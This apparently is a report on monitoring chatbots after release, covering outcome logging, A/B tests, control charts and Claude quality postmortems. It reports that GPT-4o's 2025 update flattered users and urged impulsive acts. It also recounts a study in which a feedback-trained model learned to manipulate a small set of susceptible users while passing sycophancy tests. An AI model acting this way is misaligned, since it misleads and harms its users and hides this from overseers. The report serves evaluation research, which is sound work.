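| Bern | Warns of organ failure in intensive care | 223,840 from 212 patients | 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of admission |
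| Ho Chi Minh City | Detects worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 3,406 from 15 patients | Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for the most severe cases |
| San Diego | Extracts answers from records of sepsis care | 3,766 from 60 patients | Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 2,914,264 from 791,319 patients | Predictions were less accurate in severe weather |

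The San Diego figure measures consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would still score highly. Agreement was lower on questions that required interpretation, such as whether a note meant the patient had already left hospital (90.0%).

Bern provides the best argument for keeping such logs. Its system relied partly on blood tests, and its average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last test became older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. In effect, the system treated the lack of a recent test as a sign that nobody was worried. Clinicians could easily have thought the falling score meant the patient was improving. The developers had anticipated this problem, but they found only a minor effect before release because their evaluation left out cases with missing measurements. A chatbot that summarises patient records could plausibly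 make a similar mistake.

Linking an output to a later outcome does not establish that the output caused it. In the Bern log, the chance of a further blood test in the four hours after an alarm was 74%, compared with 60% in similar periods without one. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctor may have independently noticed the same deterioration that the software detected. Noori and colleagues recommend recording how strong the evidence is for each link between an output and an outcome.

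The MedLog proposal also discusses most of the practical objections to MedLog, including storage. It estimates that a hospital would produce gigabytes to terabytes of records a day. To save space, hospitals can store references to data they already hold, or keep full details only for risky cases. But keeping full details only for cases that already look risky would hide failures that nobody suspects.

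Privacy is a harder problem, because joining a log to a patient's record requires knowing who the patient is. Anonymity protected jAImes's users but made it impossible to find out what happened to them. MedLog instead keeps patients identifiable and protects their data with access controls, encryption and local storage, and hospitals share only de-identified records or totals. The log also identifies clinicians. Penda used individual rates for coaching, but staff elsewhere might reasonably fear that a record of every ignored alert would be used against them in a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit. Noori and colleagues want clinicians to have a strong say in who sees the records and how managers use them. Companies also worry that detailed logs could help a competitor copy a model.

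Someone then has to review the records. In San Diego, a single quality report generated a median of 63 records per patient. Automated checks can handle much of the review, but people have to set the standards for them. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months, including training, on the grading criteria for one tool, Hyperscribe, or about 46 hours each. Small clinics are unlikely to have that much time to spare.

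Even a complete log covers only the tools that a hospital knows about, so a doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record in MedLog. Outcomes may also be in another organisation's files. If the patient with swollen ankles had gone to a different hospital, the outcomes field would probably have ended with the nurse's message. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and serious incidents alone are unlikely to be enough for monitoring, which should eventually extend to health outcomes, but warns that data held in separate systems may prevent this.

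## Experiments with users: does approval go with benefit?

Even if a log recorded every user's later outcome, an operator could not tell from it whether the chatbot had caused that outcome. If the positivity rate rises from 88% to 90% after an operator releases a new version, the version may be better, but the mix of users or questions may also have changed. Comparing people who chose the new version with people who kept the old one is no more reliable, because enthusiasts tend to try new things first.

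An A/B test avoids these problems by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version during the same weeks. On average, both groups contain similar people with similar questions, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version they used.

Random assignment makes the groups of users comparable, but the users who give ratings may still differ between groups. If the new version annoys people so much that they leave without rating it, its positivity rate may stay the same or even rise. It therefore helps to also compare something the log records for every user, such as whether they came back the following week.

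### How many ratings a comparison needs

A rough formula gives the number of ratings that each version needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the positivity rate and d is the smallest difference the operator wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions, which are to call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors and to aim for an 80% chance of passing that threshold. To have that chance, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. The difference between two observed rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), so setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving gives n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or about 16p(1 − p)/d².

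The table applies the formula to a positivity rate of 90%. The last column assumes that users rate 0.6% of turns, as they did in Google's coding assistant.

| Difference to detect | Ratings per version | Turns per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 576 | 96,000 |
| 2 points | 3,600 | 600,000 |
| 1 point | 14,400 | 2.4 million |
| 0.5 points | 57,600 | 9.6 million |

ChatGPT's operators could collect these numbers quickly, but those of a specialised chatbot could not. The German rheumatology chatbots received 2,671 ratings in five months. If their operators had split those ratings between two versions, they could have reliably detected only differences of about three points or more.

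The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, which they aren't if the same people rate repeatedly. If each rater leaves m ratings that correlate at ρ, the operator needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many ratings. With five ratings per person and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises from 14,400 to about 32,000.

Tests of health outcomes also need large samples to detect small changes, and their data are much more expensive to collect. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, detecting a fall of half a percentage point takes about 12,500 patients in each group, well over twice as many as the randomised trial of Penda's AI Consult had. Researchers also have to find out what happened to each patient. Measuring approval costs almost nothing, so operators have a strong practical reason to base decisions on it.

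### What operators compare, and for how long

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's small A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that the industry probably relies mainly on retention and engagement, meaning whether people keep using the product and how much. Its evidence is mostly circumstantial, namely that retention is easier to measure than helpfulness and more closely connected to revenue. Its one specific example is that OpenAI tracks hourly retention to look for regressions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

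The post mainly argues that if a company releases only the updates that keep users, this selection will gradually make its chatbot better at keeping them, even if nobody designs it to. A chatbot can keep users by being more helpful, but also by agreeing with them, ending every answer by suggesting another question, or guessing when it should say "I don't know". The post concedes that this selection pressure is weak, because each test gives only a yes or no about one update, and suggests that it probably hasn't shaped chatbots much so far.

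Short tests make the problem worse. A two-week test can't measure whether people are still using the chatbot after three months. It also captures only first reactions, so a chattier style may seem charming during the test and become tiresome after it ends. Bad advice about a job or a relationship may take months to cause trouble. An operator can keep a small random group on the old version for much longer, but those users then have to wait for improvements.

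### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of an A/B test that favoured the wrong version. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which reward signals score the model's replies and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that score highly. OpenAI combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward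 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. The thumbs data may not have been entirely new either, because OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to behave. So the ratings probably contributed, but how much is uncertain.

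Before the release, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off; several worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide; none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
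| Small A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |

OpenAI had favourable numbers, but a few experts were uneasy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

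A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. The test measured whether users liked the model, and they apparently did, so more users would only have made OpenAI more confident. A longer test might have helped, since OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But OpenAI's account doesn't give the test's size or length, so it is hard to judge how much either contributed. Extreme conversations are also easier to recognise as a problem than a small shift in an average, and the full release presumably produced many more of them.

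OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most, because it lets experts' judgement override users' approval. But it sets no threshold for how much unease among testers should block a release, and some testers will probably feel uneasy about any change in personality.

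OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes some of these changes in practice. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Measuring sycophancy directly is a clear improvement on asking only whether users liked the model. However, OpenAI called the figures preliminary, and if the graders used in training and testing were similar, the model may partly have learned to be sycophantic in ways those graders miss.

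OpenAI kept using approval as a signal. GPT-5 included a router that chose which model should answer, and OpenAI trained it on users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and measured correctness. After users complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". It said in a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Responding to feedback while separately measuring a known side effect is sensible, but it can't catch side effects that nobody has thought to measure.

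In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published a few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warned about training on approval. They trained a small language model to please simulated users, and it learned to mislead them or encourage harmful choices when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their messages and behaved properly with almost everyone else. After this training, the model often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

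A model like this would be very hard to catch with an A/B test, which compares averages. The 98% would notice nothing and the 2% would click thumbs-up, so the new version would look slightly better. However, Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations where they expected trouble, and they used other language models to play the users. They acknowledge that this feedback doesn't represent real users in general, and argue only that a small minority might plausibly give it. The study shows what such training can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

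### When a capable model does not help its users

Researchers have to measure something other than approval to learn whether users benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge.

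When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as these users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

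The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

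Second, people often did not use the right suggestion when they got it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

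This second failure matters when grading service logs. A grader that checked whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition would pass about two-thirds of these conversations, but only about a third of the users named one in their final answers. Those answers were in the researchers' questionnaire, not in the conversation, so even a perfectly accurate grader would have made the chatbots look about twice as useful as they were.

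Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results only weakly predicted the participants' results. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were no better at predicting them.

The models in the study are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can answer a question that the written scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The experiment shows that a model's medical knowledge can fail to reach its users, but a current chatbot might convey more of it.

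### Flattery that people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured approval and a possible harm in the same people. In its most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as justified, and the other half got a version that treated them as unjustified. The table compares the first group with the second.

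| What participants reported | Difference with the flattering version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

An operator that compared these two versions by users' ratings or their intention to return would choose the flattering one. The experiment also provides a comparison missing from the study of Claude's thumbs ratings, which could not show how users would have rated a more balanced reply. Replies were assigned at random here, so the difference in approval can't come from differences between the users.

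The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, with 1,605 people, which used written dilemmas in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. People also wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no detectable difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that it came from an AI, although they trusted it less when they believed that.

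It is less clear that flattery itself did the harm. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the "non-sycophantic" chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compares praise with condemnation. Much of the difference may be because the critical chatbot made people more willing to apologise than they were before. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

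Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of benefit. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants were probably in the right and did not need to apologise. The experiment measured participants' intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check later whether they had repaired the relationship.

A later experiment addressed two of these weaknesses by adding a neutral chatbot and running for three weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act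 on the advice. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

A short A/B test would miss an effect like this, and so would a long one unless the operator asked about life outside the chatbot. The effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory. People who used the sycophantic version also spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes human company seem less satisfying by comparison. Their data fit that explanation, but the evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

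In another of their experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, whereas those who preferred the challenging version tended to say it gave the most objective advice. An operator that asks users to pick between two replies could learn more by also asking why.

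### Advice that people follow and say helped

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tracked people for longer after a single conversation. They randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. The personal conversations came in eight versions, which varied in how safety-conscious, practical and personalised the advice was. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

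Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. These people rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't followed it, and their well-being had improved more. An operator that collected only these answers would have good reason to report that its chatbot was helping people.

The hobby group shows why that conclusion would be premature. In that group, 59.5% had followed some of the chatbot's advice. They also rated the advice about a point higher than those who hadn't, and their well-being showed a similar pattern. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change something, or more inclined to tell researchers what they want to hear. The people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, with no detectable difference two to three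 weeks later.

The study leaves open whether personal advice is useful. It had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. One conversation may also be too little to change someone's well-being, and advice to see a doctor or update a CV could be valuable without making anyone happier within three weeks. Personalising the advice raised the share of people who followed it from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved well-being compared with impersonal advice, though not beyond the level of the hobby group.

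The willingness to follow advice is more worrying than the lack of benefit. More than 60% of people followed even advice that an automated grader had classed as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace harmful replies before anyone could read them. Without it, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. If a chatbot gave worse advice, the share of people who followed it might not fall in proportion. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when its justification was poor. A confident reply with a plausible but wrong justification would still be a problem.

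### Trials in which approval and quality rise together

Approval should be a good guide to benefit when the same feature of a conversation pleases people and helps them. A clear explanation or a question that brings out a forgotten symptom can do both, but flattery pleases people without helping them. One experiment can't settle which case is more common, because it compares only a few versions of one chatbot. An operator that wants to use satisfaction as a substitute for efficacy needs evidence that changes that raised one have usually raised the other. The available trials are too few and too different from each other to provide that evidence.

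The insurer Alan ran a randomised experiment comparing its assistant Mo with its ordinary chat service, in which patients write directly to a doctor. In 926 suitable conversations, Lizée and colleagues offered Mo to about half of the patients. Those offered Mo rated the conversation's usefulness at 4.58 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.42 in the other group, and found the information slightly clearer (3.73 against 3.62 out of 4). Trust and perceived empathy were about the same. Speed may explain part of the difference, because the median wait for a reply was 0.2 minutes with Mo and 4.8 without it.

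However, only 17% of the patients offered Mo left ratings (about 80 people), compared with 24% of the others (about 110). If the patients offered Mo had left ratings at the same rate, there would have been about 33 more. Mo's advantage would have disappeared if those had averaged 4.0, which is still a good score, but nobody knows what ratings these patients would have given.

The trial also can't compare medical quality, because doctors did not grade the ordinary conversations as they had graded Mo's. Nobody measured patients' health. Patients who rated Mo were rating a joint service, since a doctor wrote to each of them at the end. The result is good evidence that patients accept a supervised assistant, but weak evidence that satisfaction and clinical benefit rise together.

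Trials of mental health apps measure outcomes, although patients usually report these themselves. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app that uses generative AI to support students' well-being. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to receive the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Students with the app did slightly better on positive mood, loneliness and sense of belonging. The analysis included everyone who received access, even those who hardly used it, so the results don't describe only enthusiastic users.

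The effects were small, and the evidence for those on loneliness and belonging was not strong (p = 0.038 and 0.030). Students on a waiting list also know they have received nothing, so some of the benefit may come from expecting the app to help. Comparing the app with an ordinary chatbot would be a stricter test, much like comparing advice with hobby conversations in Luettgau's study.

Other trials have put chatbots into routine hospital work. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) cites two in *Nature Medicine*. Wan and colleagues studied nurses who share outpatient reception with a language model, and Tao and colleagues studied a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. Hospitals are good places for such experiments because their records can show outcomes that a chat log can't, such as whether the patient reached the right department.

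The clearest case of approval and quality rising together is a Google study of people preparing for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guided people through the preparation in set steps. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared, confident about what to ask and satisfied, and to want to use the tool again. Independent clinicians also judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health. Medical safety was similarly high for all three.

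A structured conversation may succeed here because it addresses the first failure in Bean's transcripts, where users left out information the model needed. People can also judge fairly well whether they have a list of questions for the doctor, which is much easier than judging whether a diagnosis is right. But the patients answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before the appointment. The clinicians also judged only the preparation, so the study can't show whether patients asked better questions or received better care.

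## Detecting change and acting on it

Randomized experiments test changes that the operator has planned. A chatbot can also become worse for unplanned reasons, such as wrong server settings, an outdated guideline or users starting to ask harder questions. To notice these problems, an operator has to track the same measures every day and decide in advance how large a change calls for an investigation.

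### Control charts

Factories have used control charts for this purpose since the 1920s. The operator works out a baseline, the normal value of some measure, from a period with no known faults. It then sets limits three standard errors above and below the baseline and investigates any day outside them. For a share p of n ratings, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a chatbot receives 400 ratings a day, and 10% of them are normally negative. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so limits three standard errors from the normal rate are 5.5% and 14.5%. The operator would investigate a day with 70 negative ratings (17.5%) but not one with 50 (12.5%). By chance alone, about one day in 370 will fall outside the limits, which means roughly one false alarm a year. A day below the lower limit needs checking too, because the drop could come from a broken thumbs-down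 button rather than an improvement in the chatbot.

The limits are too narrow if the same people rate repeatedly. With five ratings per person and a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier sample-size example, the correct limits are 3.3% and 16.7%. An operator that kept the narrower limits would get a false alarm every three or four weeks and might soon ignore alarms altogether.

If the operator recalculates the baseline every day from the previous month, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline. Negative ratings could rise by half a percentage point a month, from 10% to 16% in a year, and set off almost no alarms. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review.

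Some failures are too serious to wait until a statistical limit is crossed. A single mishandled message expressing suicidal thoughts is reason enough to act, even if the day's ratings look normal. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* recommends that clinicians and developers work together to set thresholds that suit each application's clinical risk, and advises against universal cutoffs.

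### Faults in a small part of the traffic

Suppose a fault doubles the share of negative ratings from 10% to 20%, but only in the 5% of traffic that is in Portuguese. The overall share rises to 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20%, or 10.5%, an increase of a third of a standard error. The overall share would take about 200 days on average to cross the upper limit, and the operator would probably dismiss the alarm.

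A separate chart for Portuguese would reveal the fault much sooner. About 20 of the 400 daily ratings come from that group, too few for a useful daily chart, but a weekly chart would have about 140. Its upper limit is 17.6%, and with the true share at 20%, it has about a three in four chance of raising an alarm in the first week.

It is better to chart the few groups where faults are likely, such as each model version and each major language, than to split the data in every possible way. Operators can add temporary charts after a change. Two model versions, ten languages and twenty topics make 400 groups, with an average of one rating each per day. Even with enough ratings in every group, 400 charts would produce about one false alarm a day. Any split also requires the log to record the relevant detail, such as which server wrote each reply.

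### Small changes that last

Some faults make every reply slightly worse, so there is no badly affected group to find. A cumulative-sum chart can detect these by adding up small deviations from day to day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − p − k)

Here xₜ is today's share of negative ratings, p is the baseline, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

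To detect a rise from 10% to 10.5%, the operator would set k at 0.25 points. Each day it adds the day's share minus 10.25 to a running sum, S, and resets S to zero if it is negative. If S starts at zero and the next three days are at 11%, 9.5% and 12%, S goes to 0.75, then 0, then 1.75. The daily amounts average −0.25 when there is no fault, so S keeps returning to zero. A fault that raises the share to 10.5% brings the average to +0.25, so S climbs.

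If h is 15.5 points, the cumulative sum raises a false alarm about once every two years, roughly as often as random variation crosses the control chart's upper limit. The cumulative sum would detect the half-point rise after about 50 days on average, compared with about 200 for the control chart. It would detect a rise of 1.5 points in about two weeks, compared with about six weeks. But if negative ratings suddenly doubled to 20% for everyone, the control chart would normally raise an alarm on the first day and the cumulative sum on the second, so it makes sense to use both.

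Fifty days is still a long time, but with 4,000 ratings a day a suitably tuned cumulative sum would take about ten. The operators of a specialised chatbot that gets a few dozen ratings a day can't realistically detect small shifts from ratings alone.

### Finding out what changed

When a change in a metric sets off an alarm, the cause may be the chatbot, the people using it, or their willingness to click feedback buttons.

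| What may have changed | Evidence for it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Replies to the same questions get worse | Put a fixed set of questions to the live service every day |
| The questions | Ratings are stable within each topic, but the mix of topics differs | Recalculate the total with the old mix |
| The users | Newcomers give lower ratings while long-standing users' ratings hold steady | Compare people who joined before and after the change |
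| Willingness to rate | Ratings move, but grades on a random sample of conversations don't | Ask a small random sample of users directly |

Suppose 8% of ratings for writing tasks are negative, and 20% for image requests. If image requests make up 10% of ratings and writing tasks the rest, 9.2% of all ratings are negative. If the operator launches a popular image tool and image requests rise to 30% of ratings, the overall figure rises to 11.6%, although the rate for each kind of task has not changed. Weighting the new rates by the old shares gives 9.2% again.

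A fixed set of questions is the most direct test of the system, but it becomes less representative over time. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* points out that people's prompts and expectations keep changing as they gain experience with a model. A chatbot could score the same on last year's questions while its users grew less satisfied, perhaps because they had begun asking harder questions or had tried a better competitor. The operator would need to respond, but reversing its latest update wouldn't help.

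If the operator replaces the model that grades replies, every score may shift at once. To measure how much of the shift comes from the grader, the operator can have the new model grade a stored set of old replies and compare the results with their original scores.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse and inconsistent replies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the reports at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the reports to three overlapping faults in the software and hardware that run the models.

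| Fault | What went wrong | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in far more text at once | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Corrupted output | Wrong settings made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August; Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
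| Compiler error | The software that chooses the next word sometimes dropped the most probable one | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks; probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing fault went unrepaired for a month, and ratings would probably not have exposed it early. If it had doubled the rate of negative ratings from 10% to 20% among 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have risen only to 10.08%. By the sample-size formula for experiments, reliably detecting that rise would take over two million ratings from before the fault and as many from after it began. With 16% of requests affected, about 5,600 ratings from each period would be enough.

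The share of requests also understates how many people noticed. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong server. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so comparing platforms would have given engineers a useful clue.

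Anthropic's regular evaluations missed all this. In a blog post on the incident, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that checks only whether the final program runs would pass a model that made an odd error and then fixed it, although a user watching it work would see the error. The compiler fault was also erratic, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

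Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers often couldn't examine the replies that had gone wrong, so a complaint with the conversation attached was much more useful to them than a post saying that Claude had got worse.

Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the faults, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). But users' reports were hard to interpret, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The company did not immediately connect the two. Marking every infrastructure change on the same chart as the complaints would be a simple way to show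 when they coincide, although a large service makes so many changes that some will coincide with a rise in complaints by chance.

Anthropic said it would run more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service. It also added checks for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. InfoQ quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests" (small automatic checks of individual pieces of software) and thought the company relied too heavily on evaluations. He has a point, since directly testing the word-choosing software could be far more sensitive than grading whole replies. But such a test could also miss a fault that comes and goes with unrelated conditions.

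### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It covers three changes to products built around the model, mainly Claude Code. The service that other companies use to build on Claude was unaffected.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model in Claude Code did before answering. Users had complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that the lower setting reduced quality only slightly. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default, which someone looking only at the log might have taken as approval. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

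The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, by deleting the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software deleted reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. A chart split by language or topic would probably have shown little, because the bug depended on whether the session had been idle for more than an hour.

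On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing individual lines of the instructions to see the effect of each. One of these tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent, as had happened the previous summer. The company credits people who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, quotes a consultant who called the postmortem constructive but noted that it came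 about seven weeks after the first change.

Anthropic now promises to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model. It also promises to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, with a waiting period, and to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public. Gradual release seems especially valuable because it gives the operator something close to an A/B test.

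### Checking a repair

An operator can easily overestimate the benefit of a repair by comparing the day of the alarm with the day after the repair. Alarms tend to follow unusually bad days, and the next day is likely to be better even if nobody does anything. It is fairer to compare results after the repair with the original baseline, or with results from a random group of users who haven't yet received the repair.

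After jAImes's operators found the mishandled suicidal message, they ran the failed conversation again. This is a sensible first step, but it tests only one case. If a fault affected 1% of conversations and the repair did nothing, a random sample of 100 conversations after the repair would still contain no example about 37% of the time. With 300 conversations, that chance falls to about 5%. For rarer faults, the operator can write many variations of the failed conversation and keep them in the tests it runs before every release.

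Sometimes the operator can't reproduce a fault but can still reverse the change suspected of causing it. Anthropic did this as a precaution for Sonnet 4 in 2025, when it couldn't reproduce the compiler error on that model. Reversing a change is usually safer than writing new code in a hurry. OpenAI also reversed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But if complaints stop after a reversal, the operator still doesn't know whether the change caused them.

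### Training on the measure

Repairs often involve training the chatbot on the signal that revealed the problem. This can improve the chatbot, but it makes the signal less useful for monitoring.

Suppose a reply's rating is the sum of its quality and its appeal, where appeal covers everything users like that doesn't help them, such as flattery. If the two vary independently across possible replies, then in a simple statistical model the real improvement behind each extra point of rating is, on average,

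variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

If replies vary equally in quality and appeal, half of any gain in ratings is a gain in quality. As training uses up the easy ways to improve quality, the remaining replies differ mostly in appeal. Once appeal varies three times as much as quality, only a quarter of the gain in ratings is a gain in quality. Ratings can therefore keep rising after most of the improvement in quality has ended. Quality can even fall if the most appealing replies tend to be worse, as happened when Meta trained a chatbot to win more heart reactions.

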